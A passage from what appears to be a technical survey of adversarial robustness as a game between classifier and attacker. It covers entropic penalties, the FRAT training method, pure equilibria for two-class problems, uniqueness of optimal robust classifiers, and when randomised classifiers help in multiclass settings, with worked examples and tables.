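To avoid the oracle, Meunier and colleagues add an entropic penalty, which charges the attacker for departing from uniform noise over the points within its budget. With a penalty of strength α, the attacker's best response has a simple form. Its density at each point is proportional to exp(loss/α), where the loss is the mixture's average loss there. The worst-case loss for each input becomes

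α × log( average of exp(loss/α) over the points within ε )

This is a smooth, convex function of the mixing probabilities. The table shows what happens to a −1 input in the three-point game when the defender chooses each classifier with equal probability. The exact worst-case loss is 0.5.

| α | Softened worst-case loss | Probability that the attack lands where a classifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.622 |
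| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.493 | nearly 1 |

With a small α, the attack goes left and right about equally often, so it is close to the attacker's equilibrium strategy.

In practice the defender estimates the average from m random points around each input. The bound on the resulting error grows with e^(M/α), which is about 22,000 when M = 1 and α = 0.1. A smaller α brings the softened problem closer to the original one but can make it much harder to estimate. Meunier and colleagues used α = 0.001 for neural networks, which makes the bound too large to be useful. They replaced the random points with short gradient attacks, because random points in a high-dimensional space rarely fool a network.

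They tested both methods on a two-dimensional version of the three-point example. The −1 inputs formed a round cloud at the origin, and the +1 inputs formed two clouds, one centred 3 units to each side of it. The base set contained ten random linear classifiers, and the attacker tried 1,000 random points around each input. The softened method approached the oracle method's result as α shrank. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier when the attacker's budget exceeded 2.

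### Changing the classifiers as well as their weights

A mixture of poor classifiers can perform poorly even when its weights are well chosen. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with unequal +1 clouds and 20 random linear classifiers. The two methods that only adjust the weights did significantly worse than a single adversarially trained classifier, and their results varied widely between runs.

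Their own method, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), changes the classifiers too. It keeps a small number of models and repeats three steps. First, it draws perturbed inputs from the softened attack, using projected gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. Then it adjusts each model's parameters to lower the loss on those inputs. Finally, it shifts weight towards the models with lower loss. In the experiment, FRAT generally had the lowest loss and highest accuracy under attack, and its lead was clear at budgets above 2.5. Xie and colleagues also report gains on photographs, which a later section covers.

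A continuous-time version of FRAT provably comes within roughly 1/T of a mixed equilibrium after time T. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes zero-one loss, and an initial distribution that covers the whole parameter space. To get the 1/T rate, the parameters' speed must shrink like 1/T², so each classifier moves at most about 1/T over the whole run. The proven version therefore finds the equilibrium almost entirely by reweighting the initial classifiers. In practice, FRAT uses a few classifiers and relies on changing their parameters, so the theorem gives little assurance about its results.

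*On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) also represents the players' strategies with moving particles. It finds an approximate equilibrium only under extra convexity and concavity assumptions.

Newer work improves the guarantees for related games. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponential convergence in continuous time to the mixed equilibrium of zero-sum games with a fixed entropic penalty. That equilibrium differs from the one without the penalty. *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an update rule that needs no learning rate, for games whose payoff is linear in each player's choice. The expected loss has this form, but mixing probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the paper mainly covers players who can choose any vector.

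*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) draws perturbed inputs from an exponential density similar to the entropic attack's. It trains a classifier to be correct on most perturbations instead of all, so it does not look for a mixed equilibrium.

Mixing also helps in strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when the cost of changing features is moderate, much as in the game with penalties. The paper leaves efficient training of such mixtures to future work.

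## When every two-class classifier is allowed: the pure equilibrium returns

In the three-point game, the defender had only two classifiers and had to randomise between them. The theorem of Pydi and Jog mentioned earlier covers a two-class game without this limit. The defender may assign +1 to any region A that has a well-defined volume and −1 to everything else. The attacker has a budget of ε but no penalty. In Euclidean space, this game always has a pure equilibrium.

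A pure strategy for this attacker is a pair of probability distributions, one for the perturbed inputs of each class. Each must be within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of that class's original distribution, meaning the attacker can produce it without moving any probability further than ε. An error occurs when a perturbed −1 input lands inside A or a perturbed +1 input lands outside it.

### Pairing inputs from the two classes

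If the two classes are equally common, the adversarial risk at equilibrium is

(1 − D)/2

where D is the smallest total variation distance between a distribution the attacker can choose for one class and a distribution it can choose for the other. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

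The formula is easiest to derive when the attacker moves first. Write P₊ and P₋ for the perturbed distributions. The error rate is

½ P₋(A) + ½ (1 − P₊(A)) = ½ ( 1 − (P₊(A) − P₋(A)) )

The defender chooses A to maximize P₊(A) − P₋(A), and the maximum is the total variation distance between P₊ and P₋. The attacker therefore wants to make this distance as small as possible.

The attacker can bring the two classes' distributions closer together by pairing each input with one from the other class. If two paired inputs are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. Let D be the smallest share of pairs that any pairing leaves more than 2ε apart. With that pairing, the two distributions differ only on this share after the attack, so their total variation distance is at most D. No attack can make the distance smaller, because any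 two inputs that an attack moves to the same place must have started at most 2ε apart, and the attacker could have paired them.

Now suppose the defender moves first. An input is safe if the classifier gives the correct label at every point within reach of it. A safe +1 input and a safe −1 input must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. So every close pair contains at least one unsafe input. By a duality theorem Volker Strassen proved in 1965, the defender can come as close as it likes to having exactly one unsafe input in each close pair and none in the others. That gives a risk of (1 − D)/2, the same as when the attacker moves first.

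The table applies the formula to data from earlier examples.

| Data | ε | D | Risk at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold game: +1 inputs at 0.3 and 2, −1 inputs at −0.4 and −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two bell curves with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| Three points: +1 inputs at −1 and 1, −1 inputs at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the threshold game, only 0.3 and −0.4 are close enough to pair. This gives a risk of 1/4, which the best threshold also achieves, so a more complicated decision region would not help the defender.

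If one class is rarer than the other, the attacker pairs it with the closest part of the common class. The risk at equilibrium is then the share of all data made up of rare-class inputs with a close partner.

This argument works in any complete, separable metric space in which every two points have a midpoint. It proves that there is no duality gap, but it does not prove that a best region exists, so Pydi and Jog guarantee only approximate equilibria in such spaces.

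### Unions and intersections instead of averages

In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog prove that both players have an optimal strategy. Two regions have no average, but their union and intersection are also regions, and the adversarial risk satisfies

R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B)

To see why, consider the −1 inputs. The attacker can push an input into A ∪ B exactly when it can push that input into A or into B. If it can push the input into A ∩ B, it can push it into both A and B separately, but the reverse may fail because the points it can reach in A may all lie outside B. The same reasoning applies to the +1 inputs, with the region outside A and the region outside B taking the place of A and B.

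Functions with this property are called submodular, and they share many useful features with convex functions. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen used submodularity in 1973 to study statistical tests between two hypotheses when each hypothesis allows a whole set of distributions. They proved that when submodular functions define these sets, some pair of distributions is hardest to tell apart, and some best test for that pair also has the best worst-case performance over both sets. In the classification game, the hardest pair is the optimal attack and the test is the optimal classifier.

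The inequality also implies that if A and B are both optimal, their union and intersection are too. This is because neither of these two sets can have a risk below the minimum, and their risks add up to at most twice the minimum.

### The existence and shape of an optimal classifier

A defender restricted to thresholds may have no best classifier, so it is not obvious that one exists when every classifier is allowed. In the earlier example, −1 inputs were spread evenly between −2 and −1, +1 inputs were at 1, and ε was 1. No threshold was best because points on the threshold counted as errors for both classes. A defender who can use any region can include the point 0 in the +1 region. The attacker can still move every +1 input to 0, but this no longer causes an error. Only a −1 input at exactly −1 can reach 0, and such an input has probability zero, so the risk is zero.

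*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) proves that an optimal classifier exists in Euclidean space for any norm, provided that at least one class has a probability density. Without an attacker, the proof is easy because the defender can pick the more likely label separately at each point. Under attack, the loss on an input depends on the labels of all the points around it, so the defender can't choose each label separately.

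Awasthi and colleagues instead take a sequence of regions whose risks approach the minimum. They enlarge each region to include every point from which the attacker can enter it, and show that some subsequence of the enlarged regions converges, apart from a set of zero volume. The points that belong to infinitely many of the corresponding original regions form an optimal region. The density assumption keeps the set of zero volume from affecting the risk for one of the classes. The original version of the paper lacked this assumption and contained two errors, which the extended version corrects.

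They also show that some optimal +1 region has no thin parts, meaning that every point in the region lies in a ball of radius ε contained in the region. Removing the thin parts of a +1 region never increases its adversarial risk, because the attacker can no longer move nearby −1 inputs into those parts and could already move any +1 input in them out of the region.

In the bell-curve example, the defender who swapped the labels in two strips next to the boundary had a +1 region made up of the interval from −0.5 to 0 and everything above 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the adversarial risk was 0.5. The interval is too short to contain a ball of radius 0.5, so the defender can relabel it −1, which lowers the risk to 0.329. The single boundary at 0 has an even lower risk of 0.309.

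### When there is more than one optimal classifier

Two optimal classifiers can differ in ways that do not affect the adversarial risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example in which the −1 inputs make up 10% of the data and are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The +1 inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With ε = 1/8, it is optimal to answer +1 everywhere and get all the −1 inputs wrong. But the defender can also label any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 as −1 without changing the adversarial risk, because the attacker can push the −1 inputs out of this interval and cannot push the +1 inputs into it.

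Frank therefore treats two optimal classifiers A and B as equivalent if every region that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also optimal. The optimal classifier counts as unique if all optimal classifiers are equivalent. Equivalent classifiers can still have different error rates when there is no attack. In the example, the error rate is 10% for the classifier that answers +1 everywhere and 5% for the one that labels the whole middle interval −1.

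On a line, Frank derives a condition that often makes it possible to find all the optimal classifiers. Suppose a +1 interval begins at a. If the defender moves a slightly to the right, some +1 inputs near a + ε become unsafe and some −1 inputs near a − ε become safe. At the optimum these effects cancel, so

p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε)

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. With ε = 0 this is the usual rule that both labels are equally likely at the boundary. Frank also proves that, if the classes have densities, every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose intervals are all longer than 2ε. In many cases this leaves a short list of candidates, whose risks one can compare directly.

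| Data | Optimal classifiers | Unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common bell curves with means 1 and −1 and the same width | Threshold at 0 for ε ≤ 1; a constant answer for ε ≥ 1 | Only for ε < 1 |
| Equally common bell curves with the same mean, where class +1 is narrower | +1 on an interval around the mean | For every ε |
| Inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1; label +1 has probability 1/4 below 0 and 3/4 above | Any threshold between −ε and ε for ε ≤ 1/3; a constant answer for ε ≥ 1/3 | For no ε above 0 |

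In the evenly spread example, the choice between optimal classifiers again matters when there is no attack. With ε = 1/3, thresholds at 0 and 1/3 have the same adversarial risk, but their ordinary error rates are 1/4 and 1/3, respectively. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from making a classifier robust may therefore come from choosing an optimal classifier with a higher ordinary error rate than another.

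The boundary of an optimal classifier often stays within ε of the best boundary for clean data, and Frank proves this for some kinds of data. It can move farther, as it does for the two bell curves with the same mean when their standard deviations are 1 and 2. The +1 interval extends 1.36 from the mean in each direction without an attack and 2.35 with ε = 0.5, so each end moves by almost 2ε.

### Uniqueness and training

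*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes another test for uniqueness, based on the attack: for data with a density, the optimal classifier is unique exactly when some optimal attack puts no probability on points where the two labels are equally likely after the attack. For the bell curves with means 1 and −1 and ε = 0.5, the labels are equally likely only at 0, so the optimal classifier is unique. With ε = 1, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, and the labels are equally likely everywhere.

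*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives a related description based on the probability of label +1 at each point under an optimal attack. The region where this probability exceeds 1/2 is the smallest optimal +1 region, and the region where it is at least 1/2 is the largest, apart from differences that do not affect the risk.

If the data have a density and the optimal classifier is unique, a defender can safely train with a standard convex loss, because bringing that loss under attack towards its minimum also brings the adversarial risk towards its minimum. Without uniqueness, this can fail. For example, suppose both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. Let the classifier's score be 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the convex loss approaches its minimum, because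 the best score for two indistinguishable classes is zero. But the attacker can move every +1 input to the centre and every −1 input away from it, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every n, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer has a risk of 1/2.

Frank also gives rates of convergence. Suppose that after some optimal attack, the more likely label always has probability exceeding 1/2 by at least a fixed margin. Then, under mild conditions on the loss, the excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the excess training loss. Whether these bounds are the best possible is an open question.

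These results assume that the defender can choose any function. The difficulty with linear classifiers remains, because the best function may not be linear.

### A pure strategy can hide a random attack

The attacker's strategy in Pydi and Jog's theorem is a pair of distributions. It counts as pure because the attacker chooses one pair, but producing those distributions may require moving identical inputs to different places at random. The three-point data, in which half of the inputs are −1 inputs at 0, are an example.

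With ε = 1, the attacker can move every +1 input to 0 and leave the −1 inputs where they are. Both labels are then equally likely at 0, so every classifier has an error rate of 1/2. A defender who always answers −1 also has an adversarial risk of 1/2. This classifier and the deterministic attack therefore form a pure equilibrium.

With ε = 1/2, the risk at equilibrium is still 1/2, but the attacker now moves the +1 inputs to −1/2 and 1/2 and sends half of the −1 inputs to each of these points. Each point then has equal amounts of both classes. Since all the −1 inputs start at the same place, the attacker has to split them at random.

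A fixed deterministic attack does worse because it must send all the −1 inputs to a single point and can bring only one of the two groups of +1 inputs there. The defender labels that point −1 and the other group's location +1, which leaves an error rate of 1/4. If the attacker must use a deterministic rule, the max-min is 1/4 and the min-max is 1/2, so there is no pure equilibrium.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a best response to a known classifier never needs randomness. For example, doing nothing is a best response for the attacker against a classifier that always answers −1. But if the attacker committed to doing nothing, the defender would switch to a classifier that makes no errors.

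On a line, the attacker needs to split inputs only if a single point has positive probability. Otherwise it can produce the same perturbed distributions as an attack that splits inputs by moving each class's inputs without changing their order, so that the lowest tenth of the inputs goes to the lowest tenth of the new distribution, and so on. This rule is deterministic, and it never moves an input further than the longest move in the original attack.

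### Turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one

Since the game has a pure equilibrium, the defender cannot lower the risk by randomising. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove this more constructively in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. Given any randomised two-class classifier, they show how to find a deterministic one that is at least as robust.

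Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier outputs +1 at x. For each α between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier h_α outputs +1 where h(x) > α and −1 elsewhere. The proof compares the risk of h with the average risk of these threshold classifiers.

For an input labelled −1, let s be the highest value of h within the attacker's reach. Against the randomised classifier, the attacker causes an error with probability s. The attacker can fool the threshold classifier h_α if some point within reach has h above α, which happens exactly when α < s. If α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this also happens with probability s.

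For a +1 input, let m be the lowest value of h within reach. The attacker causes an error against the randomised classifier with probability 1 − m. It can fool h_α if some point within reach has h at or below α. This is so for every α above m, which again has probability 1 − m. Averaging over all inputs gives

R(h) = average of R(h_α) over α between 0 and 1

At least one threshold classifier h_α must do at least as well as the average, so its adversarial risk is no higher than that of h.

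The proof works because the place where h is highest is the best destination for a −1 input against every threshold. The attacker must choose one destination before the draw against the randomised classifier, but can choose a different one for each threshold classifier. This extra freedom doesn't help the attacker here, because the same destination is best against all of them.

Suppose the defender mixes two classifiers with equal probability. For α below 1/2, the threshold classifier answers +1 if either of the two does. For α of 1/2 or more, it answers +1 only if both do. The table shows the risks of these threshold classifiers in two examples. The first is the three-point game with ε = 1. The second, from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, has half of the data at one +1 point in the plane and the rest divided equally among three −1 points around it. Its two classifiers are linear, and no linear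 classifier has a risk below 1/3.

| Classifier | Risk with three points on a line | Risk with four points in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 1 | 1/3 |
| Equal mixture | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| +1 if either answers +1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| +1 only if both answer +1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In both examples, the mixture's risk is the average of the two rows below it. The mixture beats each of its classifiers, but a single deterministic rule beats the mixture. In the plane example, this rule assigns +1 to a wedge between the two lines, and the attacker cannot make it err.

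The same construction applies to defences used in practice. For a mixture of M classifiers, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote that outputs +1 if the classifiers that output +1 have a total weight above α. For a defence that adds random noise to each input, the threshold classifier outputs +1 if more than a fraction α of the noisy copies are classified as +1. With α = 1/2, this is the usual form of randomised smoothing.

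However, a defender may still prefer the mixture for practical reasons. The best α need not be 1/2, and finding it requires estimating the adversarial risk of each vote, which is hard to do for neural networks. A vote must also run all M classifiers on every input, whereas a mixture runs only one.

### Which sets of classifiers gain nothing from mixing

The threshold classifier helps the defender only if it is one of the allowed classifiers. In the three-point game, the defender had no classifier that always answers −1, and in the plane, a linear classifier cannot have a wedge as its +1 region. This is why mixing helped in both cases.

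Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition under which mixing does not help. Suppose the union and the intersection of any two +1 regions of classifiers in the base set are also +1 regions of classifiers in the set. Then mixing finitely many of these classifiers cannot lower the adversarial risk below the best achievable with a single one. This is because a weighted vote outputs +1 at the points where every classifier in some group with enough total weight outputs +1. Its +1 region is therefore a union of intersections of the original regions, so it is also the +1 region of a classifier in the base set.

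The set of all measurable regions satisfies the condition. So does the set of classifiers on a line that output +1 above a threshold t. Given any two of their +1 regions, one contains the other, so the union is the larger region and the intersection is the smaller. A defender in the threshold game therefore gains nothing by mixing thresholds when the attacker can move each input separately. For example, mixing the thresholds −0.3 and 0.2 gives a risk of 1/4, the same as using −0.3 alone.

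Yet the same mixture halved the risk, from 1/4 to 1/8, when the attacker had to add the same vector to every input. The proof fails for that attacker because the attacker wants to move a −1 input to where h is highest and a +1 input to where h is lowest, and a single vector may not do both.

### Why a penalty makes randomising useful again

This result seems to conflict with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, in which a mixture can beat a given deterministic classifier and no pure equilibrium exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that results in favour of deterministic classifiers assume a very large set of classifiers, while real defenders have smaller ones. The smaller set explains the three-point game, but Pinot and colleagues also allow a very large set. The main difference is that they penalize the attacker for moving inputs.

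The threshold argument shows what the penalty changes. Suppose the attacker loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves. Consider one input, and let u be the probability that the randomised classifier gets it wrong if it stays in place. Let s be the highest probability of an error within reach. The attacker either leaves the input alone and gets u, or moves it and gets s − λ. Its best payoff is the larger of the two:

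s − min(s − u, λ)

Now consider the threshold classifiers. A share u of them already get the input wrong, so the attacker leaves it in place and gets 1. Another share s − u get it right but can be fooled, which gives the attacker 1 − λ. The rest cannot be fooled and give it nothing. The average payoff is

u + (s − u)(1 − λ) = s − λ(s − u)

This is never less than the payoff against the randomised classifier, because λ(s − u) is at most λ and at most s − u. It is strictly greater whenever s − u lies strictly between 0 and 1. The attacker now benefits from adapting to each threshold, since it can avoid the penalty on the thresholds where moving the input would achieve nothing. So the average no longer guarantees that some threshold classifier is as good as the randomised one.

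In the following example, none of them is. Let ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, and suppose half of the data are inputs at 0 with label −1 and half are inputs at 1 with label +1. A deterministic classifier that gets both points right gives the attacker a payoff of 1 − λ = 0.5, because the attacker can move every input to the other point. A constant classifier gets half of the data wrong without any attack, so the attacker's payoff is also 0.5, and no deterministic classifier can make it lower.

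Suppose instead that the defender answers +1 with probability 0.3 for inputs below 1/2 and 0.7 for inputs of 1/2 or more. If the attacker leaves an input alone, the classifier errs with probability 0.3. Moving the input raises this to 0.7, but the gain of 0.4 is less than the penalty of 0.5, so the attacker moves nothing and gets 0.3. Against a deterministic classifier, a successful move raises the probability of an error from 0 to 1, which is more than the penalty.

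## Three or more classes: randomising can help even when every classifier is allowed

With two classes and no penalty for moving inputs, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues could replace any randomised classifier with a deterministic one by comparing the probability of predicting +1 with a threshold. With three classes, the classifier has several probabilities at each point, so a single threshold is no longer enough. Randomising can then lower the adversarial risk even if the defender may use any classifier.

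### Three points at the corners of a triangle

For example, suppose three equally likely inputs, with labels 1, 2 and 3, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.55. It can therefore move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, which is 0.5 from each. It cannot move all three to the same point, because the centre of the triangle is about 0.577 from every corner and any other point is further from at least one of them.

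A deterministic classifier gives one label at each midpoint, so at least one of the two inputs that can reach it is unsafe. At most one of the three inputs is therefore safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that always gives the same label has a risk of exactly 2/3.

A randomised classifier can do better. At any point the attacker can reach from two of the inputs, the classifier chooses between their two labels with equal probability. At any point reachable from only one input, it gives that input's label. The attacker can then cause an error with probability 1/2 on each input, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier can achieve a lower risk. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that a classifier labels each input correctly under the worst attack. At the midpoint between inputs 1 and 2, the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. The same holds for the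 other pairs. Adding the three inequalities and dividing by 2 gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the average probability of a correct label is at most 1/2 and the risk is at least 1/2.

This defence is an equal mixture of two classifiers. The first labels the midpoint of inputs 1 and 2 as 1, the midpoint of inputs 2 and 3 as 2, and the midpoint of inputs 3 and 1 as 3. The second gives each midpoint the label of the other input. Either classifier alone has a risk of 1, because the attacker can move every input to a midpoint with the wrong label. But for any given input, the two classifiers fail at different midpoints, so the attacker cannot fool both at once.

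Now suppose the attacker moves first. A deterministic attack can bring two inputs together and leave the third alone, which guarantees an error rate of at least 1/3. If the attacker instead sends each input to either of its two midpoints with equal probability, every midpoint has equal amounts of two classes, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2.

When both sides play deterministic strategies, the min-max is 2/3 and the max-min is 1/3. Letting the attacker randomise raises the max-min to 1/2, and letting the defender randomise lowers the min-max to 1/2, so both sides have to randomise. As in the game with two classifiers, splitting each class equally between two nearby points would mean that only the defender has to randomise.

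The budget matters too:

| Budget ε | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier | Best fixed deterministic attack | Best fixed randomised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a larger budget, the attacker moves all three inputs to the centre, and the game has a pure equilibrium again.

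### Conflict graphs

The same reasoning works for any finite set of inputs. The conflict graph has a point for each input, and two points are joined if they have different labels and the attacker can move them to the same place. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, also record conflicts among three or more inputs, which occur when all their labels are different and the attacker can move them all to the same place.

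Let p be the probability of an input, and let q be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The best randomised classifier solves a linear programme:

maximise the sum of p × q over all inputs, with every q ≥ 0 and the q's in every conflict adding up to at most 1

A single input counts as a conflict of size one, so no q exceeds 1. The constraints are necessary because the label probabilities at the common place add up to 1. They are also sufficient because, at each place, the defender can give each label a probability equal to the largest q among the inputs with that label that can get there. The inputs with these largest values form a conflict, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the defender can give the remainder to any label.

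For a deterministic classifier, every q is 0 or 1. The defender then chooses which inputs to protect, maximising their total probability while ensuring that no two conflict.

In the dual of the linear programme, the attacker divides each input's probability among the conflicts that contain it and moves each share to the place that all the inputs in that conflict can reach. In the triangle, each input has probability 1/3 and sends 1/6 to each of its two midpoints. The defender can label only one class correctly at each midpoint, so it classifies at most 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 of the total probability correctly. A linear programme and its dual have the same value, so there is no duality gap when both sides may randomise. A deterministic attack has to send each input's whole probability to one place.

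With two classes, the graph is bipartite because every edge joins a +1 input to a −1 input, so the programme always has a solution in which every q is 0 or 1. The threshold argument still applies. For a random α between 0 and 1, the defender protects the +1 inputs whose q is above α and the −1 inputs whose q is above 1 − α. This never protects two conflicting inputs, because their q's would have to add up to more than 1, and at least one α does as well as the average.

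This argument works only if neighbours in the graph follow opposite rules. On a cycle with an odd number of points, two neighbours must follow the same rule. The table shows the results for cycles of equally likely inputs where only neighbours can meet.

| Number of inputs in the cycle | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier | Best fixed deterministic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
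| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 7 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

Three labels are enough for the cycle of five, because inputs that are not neighbours can share a label. For example, the labels in order could be 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3.

### Grouping inputs from several classes

In the two-class game, the attacker had to pair inputs from opposite classes. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends this to any number of classes. It uses multimarginal optimal transport, which matches several distributions at once instead of two. The attacker forms groups with at most one input from each class, and a placeholder takes the place of any missing class.

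The defender's best reply to an attack is to pick the most common label at each place, so its accuracy is the sum of the largest class shares over all places. The attacker minimises this accuracy plus any penalty for moving inputs. García Trillos and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a multimarginal transport problem, and that there is no duality gap when the defender may use randomised classifiers. Their theorem covers a budget as well as penalties on distance, and applies to continuous data. For a finite data set, solving the transport problem and its dual gives an equilibrium strategy for each player.

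They also point out that the attacker should not always form the largest possible groups. Suppose the budget in the triangle is 0.6, so all three corners can meet, and that each corner has a partner with a different label 1.1 further out. All six inputs are equally likely. Bringing the three corners together leaves the partners unmatched and causes two errors in six, while pairing each corner with its partner causes three.

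The triangle is their example of a game in which the defender has to randomise, and Dai and colleagues found it independently. García Trillos and colleagues also solve it for unequal classes. Let w be the share of the most common class. If w is at least 1/2, always answering with that class is optimal and has a risk of 1 − w, so randomising does not help. If w is below 1/2, the best randomised classifier has a risk of 1/2, while the best deterministic one has a risk of 1 − w.

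For example, suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 make up 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 of the data. The attacker moves 0.25 from each of classes 1 and 2 to the midpoint between them, 0.15 from each of classes 1 and 3 to their midpoint, and 0.1 from each of classes 2 and 3 to their midpoint. This uses all the data and puts equal amounts of two classes at every midpoint. The risk is 0.5 with a randomised classifier and 0.6 with the best deterministic one.

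### Which data sets can reward randomising

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, ask which finite data sets allow a randomised classifier to beat every deterministic one. They observe that finding the best deterministic classifier is a set packing problem, where the goal is to choose items with the largest total weight so that no listed group contains more than one chosen item. Finding the best randomised classifier is the fractional version of this problem, in which the defender may choose part of an item.

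Randomising can help only if the conflicts have at least one of three features:

- **An uncovered clique.** Every two inputs in some set conflict, but the attacker cannot move the whole set to one place. The triangle is an example.
- **An odd hole.** Five or more inputs, an odd number, form a cycle in which only neighbours conflict.
- **An odd anti-hole.** Five or more inputs, again an odd number, form a ring in which each one conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

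The proof splits the gain from randomising into two parts. The first is any accuracy that randomised classifiers lose when the q's in every clique must add up to at most 1, even if the whole clique cannot meet. Deterministic classifiers already satisfy this constraint because they can protect at most one input in a clique. The loss can be positive only if there is an uncovered clique. The second part is any advantage that randomised classifiers still have over deterministic ones under the constraint. A theorem about perfect graphs, which are the graphs without odd holes or odd anti-holes, implies that this part is zero if the conflict graph is perfect.

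In the triangle, the rule lowers the best randomised accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3, which is also the best deterministic accuracy, so the whole gain from randomising comes from the first part. In the cycle of five, the largest cliques are pairs, which can already meet, so the rule changes nothing and the whole gain comes from the second part. For an anti-hole with seven equally likely inputs, where the inputs in each clique can all meet, the lowest risk is 5/7 without randomising and 2/3 with it.

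If a set of labelled points has one of the three features, randomising helps for some choice of probabilities for those points but may not help for others, as the triangle with one very common class shows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that a computer can check for the features in polynomial time. But deciding whether randomising lowers the risk by at least a given amount is co-NP-complete, so a fast method that works for all data sets is unlikely to exist. They conjecture that the same is true of any exact test for whether randomising helps at all.

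How the budget measures distance also matters. Many attacks on images limit the change to each pixel separately, so the points an attacker can reach form a box. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, because this is true of intervals and each pixel can be treated separately. Uncovered cliques therefore cannot occur under this kind of budget, and only odd holes and odd anti-holes can make randomising useful.

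### How large the gain can be

The triangle example extends to K classes if the inputs are K equally likely points, all the same distance apart, and the budget is just large enough for any two to meet, but no three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so its risk is at least 1 − 1/K. A randomised classifier that chooses between the two possible labels at each meeting place has a risk of 1/2. With ten classes the risks are 0.9 and 0.5, and the difference approaches 1/2 as K grows.

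The attacker needs to randomise only when the number of classes, K, is odd. If K is even, the attacker can divide the inputs into pairs and move both inputs in each pair to their midpoint. This deterministic attack guarantees an error rate of 1/2, which no deterministic attack can exceed, so only the defender has to randomise. If K is odd, one input has no partner, and the best deterministic attack guarantees only 1/2 − 1/(2K).

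These examples have one input per class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the gain can also approach 1/2 with many inputs per class, for all the usual measures of the attacker's budget, including per-pixel limits. They use triangle-free graphs in which any set of points without conflicts is a small share of the total. Chung, Cleve and Dagum had earlier shown how to build such graphs in steps, each of which lowers the upper bound on that share by a third. Without triangles, at most two inputs can be perturbed to the same point, so a randomised classifier can protect each input with probability 1/2. For n inputs, the number of classes needed grows no faster than √(n/log n). However, the data may need many dimensions, and nothing suggests that real data look like this.

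Randomising can at most halve the risk. Any randomised classifier can be replaced with a deterministic one that outputs the label with probability above 1/2, if there is one. If the randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability above 1/2 under the worst attack, the deterministic one labels it correctly under every attack. On every other input, the worst attack makes the randomised classifier err with probability at least 1/2, so its risk is at least half the share of these inputs. The deterministic classifier can err only on these inputs, so its risk is at most twice that of the randomised one. So if the best randomised risk is close to zero, the best deterministic risk is too.

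### Measurements on images

Dai and colleagues estimated the lowest possible risk on the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total length of the attacker's change. Solving the full ten-class problem takes too much computation because the number of possible conflicts is enormous, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the answer.

To get a lower bound on the risk, they kept only conflicts between two inputs. This bound is the exact optimal risk in an easier game, where the classifier is also given two labels, one of which is correct. In the triangle with a budget of 0.6, this extra information would reduce the risk from 2/3 to 1/2. They also computed tighter bounds by adding conflicts among three and four inputs.

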